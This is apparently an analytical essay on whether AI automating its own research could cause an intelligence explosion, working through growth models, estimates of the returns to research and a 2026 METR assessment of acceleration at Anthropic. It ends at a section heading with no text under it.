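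The time horizon has one advantage, which is that it is measured in hours, a unit with a true zero. A 12-hour task therefore takes a person six times as long as a 2-hour one, but it does not necessarily need six times the intelligence. Suppose a long task is a chain of short steps and a model has a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Halving that chance doubles the horizon, so a model could double its horizon repeatedly just by making fewer mistakes. The same assumption implies that the 50 per cent horizon should be 3.1 times the 80 per cent one. METR's ratios run from about four to ten, so a constant rate of mistakes cannot be the full explanation. Some tasks of a given length are evidently much harder for a model than others, so length is only a rough measure of difficulty.

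The trend claim is well supported when it is about something people can count, such as operations per dollar or hours of programming work. Anthropic has tried to add another such quantity with an internal index that estimates the share of its research that its models lead. Some facts do not depend on the choice of scale, including the order in which models improved and the dates when they first managed particular tasks. In March 2023, the best model METR had measured could finish about half of the programming tasks that take a person four minutes. Three years later, the best could finish about half of those that take a working day or more.

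## Models of intelligence that improves itself

People have done nearly all the research behind the gains in machine ability so far. If AI systems take over this research, progress might speed up enormously, as Good predicted in 1965. Economists have since turned his idea into equations. In the simplest models, the outcome depends on how much AI software improves each time research effort doubles, which researchers can try to measure.

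### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's argument, which Thorstad quotes, takes up only two sentences. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

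He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make (quoted in the transcript *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*).

The first three steps are hard to dispute. If people can design the machine, a better designer than people could presumably design a better one. But an explosion also requires each machine to improve on its predecessor by enough, and soon enough, for the gains to mount up, and the passage gives no reason to expect this.

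Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. He uses "AI" for human-level machine intelligence, "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for anything as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He defends the first claim partly by an argument from evolution. He thinks AI will lead to AI+ because people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving. Training a network is such a method, since engineers can enlarge the network or refine the procedure. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses.

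Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++ relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence would then grow more than tenfold in 25 generations.

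Chalmers recognised that the thesis might be false, because intelligence might have a ceiling or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Every generation would still be better than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. The thesis is also about generations, not years, so progress would slow even with constant gains if each generation took longer to design than the last.

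### The growth equation

Economists handle the size and the timing of the gains together. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. The software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

The equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) both build on it. Cunningham and colleagues measure A as efficiency, so software counts as twice as good if it needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. By one such measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

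The exponent b represents how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent c represents how well researchers work in parallel. At c = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software, R^c / A^b. More research raises this rate, and every past improvement lowers it. The rate stays constant only if R^c and A^b grow equally fast, which happens when A grows c/b times as fast as R. This ratio, r = c/b, is the return to research, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

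When people do the research, progress can be exponential at any value of r if research effort grows exponentially. With r = 0.7, for example, tripling effort every year makes software about 2.2 times better (3^0.7) every year. The trend claim could therefore be true without any self-improvement, for as long as people can keep increasing their effort at that rate.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. If software that is twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much research, R grows in proportion to A. With b = 1 and suitable units, the growth rate becomes A^(r−1), and each doubling of quality takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. At r = 0.7 it is 1.23, so each takes about 23 per cent more. If the first doubling takes a year, the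 later ones take the following times.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold improvement | Millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.57 years | 0.29 years | after 5.8 years | after 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | after 10 years | after 20 years |
| 0.7 | 2.3 years | 6.5 years | after 30 years | after 273 years |

At r = 1.2 the equation gives infinite quality after 7.7 years, so it must stop being accurate before then. At r = 0.7 progress never stops but falls further and further behind exponential growth. Kurzweil's equation for knowledge about computing, before he added growing expenditure, is the case r = 1.

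Thorstad uses a much faster model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to show how strong the assumption of hyperbolic growth is. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An intelligence explosion in the economists' sense could take years and still satisfy the equation.

A in the equation is the efficiency of software, not intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues connect the two through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate from Epoch AI's data that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying software efficiency by the same factor adds just as many. Each doubling of efficiency would then add about 4.5 points. If AI systems did all the research with fixed computing power, the ECI would rise at a constant rate if r = 1, faster and faster if r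 = 1.2, and more and more slowly if r = 0.7.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research involves both thinking of improvements and training models to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. AI systems that think faster would not necessarily reduce the computing power these experiments need.

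One way to include experiments is to write research effort as R = A^s × E^(1−s), where E is the computing power available for them and s is the weight of AI thinking. If E stays fixed, doubling A multiplies research effort by only 2^s, so an explosion requires s × r, rather than r, to exceed 1. With equal weights (s = 0.5) and r = 1.2, s × r is 0.6, and each doubling of software quality takes 32 per cent longer than the last. If research didn't need experiments, the same r would produce an explosion.

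Even this formula may overstate progress, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. At the other extreme, every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, and research effort is the smaller of A and E. Once A exceeds E, extra thinking adds nothing, so research effort stays constant. With b = 1, software then improves by the same absolute amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

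Economists describe such cases by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough thinking can raise research effort without limit even when E is fixed, but if it is below 1, a fixed E limits research effort. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using two versions of the formula and data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as the leading models grow. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers need ever larger tests, and a given stock of computers will support fewer of them each year.

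Training compute can limit progress in another way. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, ability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the software level, A. Better software raises ability only until A reaches T, and then ability stays at T². They use this formula as an illustration, but they accept evidence that past software improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones.

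In practice, computing power keeps growing. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year by one estimate, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. A shortage of experiments would therefore make AI progress depend on the growth of computing power, but wouldn't stop it. Companies need time to build factories and data centres, though, so this feedback loop is probably much slower than one that involves only software.

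### Evidence on the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. According to Asterisk magazine's summary, productivity in each field kept growing at its old rate while the number of researchers rose sharply. Doubling chip density every two years, the pace of Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

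Thorstad adds two more examples. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their agricultural research budgets by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but crop yield growth fell by 15 per cent.

Not all economists accept the general finding. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* summarises a study by Fort and coauthors, who examined research investment, patents and growth at American businesses over more than four decades. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to. Both findings could be true if the average patent now covers a smaller advance, since a count of patents doesn't measure each one's value.

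Falling research productivity shows that b is greater than zero, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether r is greater than one. Although Moore's law is a famous example of diminishing returns, it is poor evidence that r is below one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Chip research got much harder, yet each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. If AI systems had done all this research, and their output had risen in proportion to chip density, the model would have predicted an explosion. In reality, chip-makers also need factories, and density isn't the same as useful computing power.

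For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues use the same method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that research effort roughly triples every year, because the staff of the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips slightly faster. They use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency also triples every year, which gives an r of 1. They also list several other estimates of efficiency growth, and r varies greatly depending on which one is used.

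| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, a 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. Each is also uncertain, because companies have disclosed little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Some of what counts as better software may be better training data, which companies buy or filter and may not be able to improve indefinitely. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

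### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first argues that the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary, and that it needs extraordinary evidence rather than a few suggestive considerations. This is a fair reply to Good's "unquestionably". It is less effective against the growth model, where acceleration requires only that r be greater than 1. Such values are not extraordinary, since Moore's law had an r of about 5, and assuming that r is below 1 also requires evidence. His objection is stronger against the claim that r stays above 1 through ten or twenty doublings, because nearly all the evidence comes from a period in which people did the research.

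He also argues that discoveries get harder to make because the easy ones are made first, just as the easy fish in a pond are caught first. He says replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept diminishing productivity because b already represents it, and Thorstad acknowledges that many of them build it into their models. They reply that the amount of research effort also changes. In the fishing analogy, if every catch paid for enough extra boats, the total catch could keep accelerating even though each fish was harder to find than the last. The number of boats and the difficulty of finding fish both compound, and whether the boats outpace the difficulty again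 depends on r.

His objection about bottlenecks is stronger. The parts of an algorithm that engineers can't improve limit its speed. If those parts take up a tenth of the running time, the whole can run at most ten times as fast, however much engineers speed up the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example in which training requires two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even perfecting that one would at most double overall efficiency. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the gains it is good at finding.

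Tadepalli's model partly addresses Thorstad's objection. In it, AI never takes over every research task, and the remaining researchers concentrate on the tasks that only people can do. If those are a tenth of the total and no task can make up for another, research can speed up tenfold at most, as in Thorstad's example. But Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The limit is then about 370-fold, and it rises as the human share of tasks shrinks. An explosion is therefore still possible if that share shrinks fast enough. Thorstad's objection still applies to any part of research that AI cannot take over at all.

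### The calculations of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate the loop's current strength. They multiply r, which they put at 1, by the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point and by 6.5, the slope that connects the ECI to efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1, so one extra point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

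Cunningham and colleagues take the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI brought any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The loop would then have about three-fifths of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it also overstates the gain in research, since engineers are only one input. But they believe the benefit per point has been rising, so they don't rule out an acceleration soon.

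The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength, so the difference must come mainly from his inputs. Other plausible inputs give a similar answer. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Replacing the fourfold figure with this range, over the same 16 points, gives only 2 to 4 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

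The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent per point. The original estimate of 9 per cent would then be above the threshold, and an acceleration should already have begun. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold is over 40 per cent. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by this much, so neither Naam's factor nor the milder result of Cunningham and colleagues can be very firm.

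Tadepalli gets a less pessimistic result by separating two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, but simpler models imply this by treating capability and efficiency as interchangeable. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and so do less of each. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

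Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and published estimates of efficiency to put the return on capability at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of random draws from the uncertain inputs. That share ranged from zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the need for experiments, so the 49 per cent is not a forecast, and the true probability is lower if that need is serious.

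Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas show that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That seems right but limited, because any positive value of b would make each unit of progress cost more, and progress under Moore's law became more expensive in the same way.

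### The assumption that divides the forecasts

Most people who expect acceleration also accept diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome them once AI systems do the research themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, makes a similar case from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had, in his account, solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because it also has results a computer can check and many easy gains that a persistent worker could find by combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He adds that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

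The two sides disagree about how much research effort rises when AI gets better. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, infers this from a period in which AI assisted human researchers, while Patel and Forethought consider a later stage in which AI has replaced them. If AI can do the whole job, research effort might rise in proportion to the quality of the software, as in the simple model with r = c/b. But if research still depends on human judgment or scarce experiments, effort will rise much less, and diminishing returns will outweigh the increase. Chalmers's proportionality thesis rests on the same assumption of proportionality, because it requires that more intelligence always produce proportionately better design, whatever else design may need. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones reaches a similar view of research in general, finding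 that the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest where research depends on experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but checking that a new training method works in a leading model may take a very large training run. Patel's argument is therefore more convincing for the parts of AI research where tests are quick, such as making existing models run faster.

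An acceleration in AI research might also not spread to intelligence in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could improve at AI research ever faster while its other abilities improved steadily or stalled for lack of data. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that gains in mathematics and coding carry over to most other jobs. METR has judged that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Hanson mentions other readings of the data, including a one-time jump and the effects of training towards the benchmarks. If he is right about transfer, an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense could occur without the trend claim being true of intelligence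 as a whole.

Companies could test the disputed assumption directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of experiments would be unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

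## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

Outsiders have mostly had to guess, from public scores and surveys, how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve. In 2026 METR, which measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

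### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

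The main measurement of acceleration uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate relies partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document that comes with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating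 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

METR based its overall conclusion partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some members disagreed with the estimate.

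### How firm the doubling is

The published interval makes the benchmark result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which probably makes the assumption about difficulty matter more.

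With models from all developers in the analysis, METR's estimate drops to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. Any error in the earlier rate would change the result. If the true earlier rate was a fifth higher than the scores suggest, 1.9 becomes about 1.6. The best score on the public version of the index has risen steadily since 2024, with no such doubling across the industry.

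The estimate may also be too low. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. METR also says that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain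 why it has lasted. That is reasonable for a single breakthrough, which would give a one-time gain without raising the rate of progress afterwards. It is less obvious for hiring, because a company can keep hiring faster than it used to.

Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. METR could not publicly describe the estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts that it saw. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR, but he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. The public therefore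 has to trust METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that person's work.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

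1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Compute has not sped up, so software must supply all the extra progress. If each used to supply one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two to four means that software must supply three. Cotra puts the speed-up in software at 2.5 to 3 times, then uses 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
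2. Better software comes from labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If the supply of experiments keeps to its old path, software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to keep the doubled pace going. After several months of this, Cotra thinks, the labour speed-up may be about 10 times.

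She means that it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside, not the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way.

The third step can matter more than her rounding suggests. Take the growth equation with a return to research of 1 and no duplication of work, and suppose that software had been getting three times as good every year. After six months at double speed, it is 3 times as good as at the start, instead of 1.7 times. Each further improvement is then about 1.7 times as hard to find as it would have been at the old speed. Keeping up the double speed takes 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5, times the research effort, which by the second step means 12 times the labour. Without the third step, it would take 4 times the labour.

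The result also depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The following figures assume that AI is responsible for 80 per cent of it and that software and compute previously contributed equally. They leave out the third step.

| Overall acceleration | Acceleration due to AI alone | Speed-up in software | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
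| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

So accelerations that METR would not find surprising correspond to anything from a doubling of labour to an eighteenfold increase, even before the other assumptions are changed. Weighting labour and experiments equally is another weak point. Cotra's 4 to 9 becomes about 3 to 5 if labour counts for two-thirds of research effort and experiments for one-third, and 8 to 27 if those weights are reversed.

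A doubling caused by extra labour does count against the extreme case in which a shortage of experiments makes further thinking useless. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within the next twelve months. But it isn't confident about this, and says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That is a demanding condition, because the slope of METR's line would have to keep rising. It rose once, in late 2025, and if the line stays straight from there, efficiency will grow exponentially at a faster rate but won't explode. The best evidence on whether the slope is still rising comes from the unreleased models, and there are only three of them.

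### Reports from staff

In October, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that the new figure agrees well with her estimate.

The agreement should not carry much weight. The figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where people voted with emoji. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. For example, an engineer may set up an experiment in an afternoon but still wait a week for the result.

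METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported for an earlier model. Taken literally, the claim meant that the company would be just as happy with staff who had no AI but did everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which the paper considered very unlikely.

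People in the wider industry report smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by a median of 3 times. Speed would rise more than value if people used AI partly for jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. The respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Even those numbers may be too high, since people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a METR experiment in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

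Counts of output don't depend on self-report, but they have other problems. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models this implies that researchers' total output more than doubled. For example, if coding and other work matter equally and researchers still spend the same time on the other work, 8 times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The argument holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI may simply write longer programs. Kwa says that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

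### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public estimates rose through the autumn. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) follows the last steps in that rise. The estimates matter beyond the company because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI brings progress to twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that point is reached, the company has committed to protect its models better against theft and to monitor its own research more closely.

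| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| September | Index of research automation | Claude led 26 per cent of AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Speed-up of about 1.7 times |
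| Early November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true. The system card assesses one model, while the prospectus relies on the overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", so Anthropic's determination is partly a forecast.

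METR thinks Anthropic could have said more in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the risk report and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In his statement on 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

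The automation index counts work in which Claude takes the lead and people supervise, rather than measuring speed, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. If 26 per cent meant 26 per cent of researchers' working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went on as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A doubling of speed would have to come mostly from faster work on the tasks that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR about AI working mainly as an assistant. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

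The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A share can't pass 100 per cent, so the curve must flatten. We can't tell from two points six months apart whether it will flatten at 95 per cent or at 60, and the difference matters a great deal if the remaining tasks delay the rest.

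### Research tasks at OpenAI and in an outside test

OpenAI also says that it has automated part of its research. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed a person to step in. These tasks count as successes, but they still take up a researcher's attention, and someone has to notice when the agent has gone wrong. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning itself by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

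The laboratories choose and score their own tasks, so outside judges are useful. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and those authors may have been harder to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents had to decide what to try and judge whether the answer was good, a part of research that benchmarks mostly leave out.

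AECI consists of tasks with clear instructions and results that a grader can check, and METR says it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. Anthropic might be doubling its pace on these well-defined tasks while improving much more slowly on the kind that Kirgis and colleagues tested. METR also reports that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

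### One company and no comparison group

An experiment on AI's effect would compare similar research teams with and without it. Anthropic has no team without it, and METR has found it hard to recruit people to work without AI even among ordinary programmers. In August 2025, METR began repeating an earlier experiment with newer tools and more people (METR 2026). More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably benefit most from AI, so the remaining sample makes it look less useful than it is. METR concluded that the new data were unreliable.

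The only available comparison for Anthropic is with its own past, when it also had fewer staff, less data and different research methods. It would be much easier to separate AI's effect from other causes if several companies had automated their research to different degrees and progress had sped up most at those that had automated most. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

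Anthropic's commercial interests make its own claims harder to assess. The company listed its shares on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report and nine days after announcing that it had met its threshold. Investors may like to hear that a company's product is speeding up its research. In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that the prospectus had already described the delay to investors as a business risk.

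Not all the incentives favour exaggeration, however. Meeting the threshold brings costs and obligations, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. METR also complained that the August report made the acceleration look too small. But METR has its own interests, since it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising the redactions could reduce that access. Its finding of a speed-up seems more credible than Anthropic's statements alone, but it is one team's interpretation of data that it can't share.

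### What researchers expect

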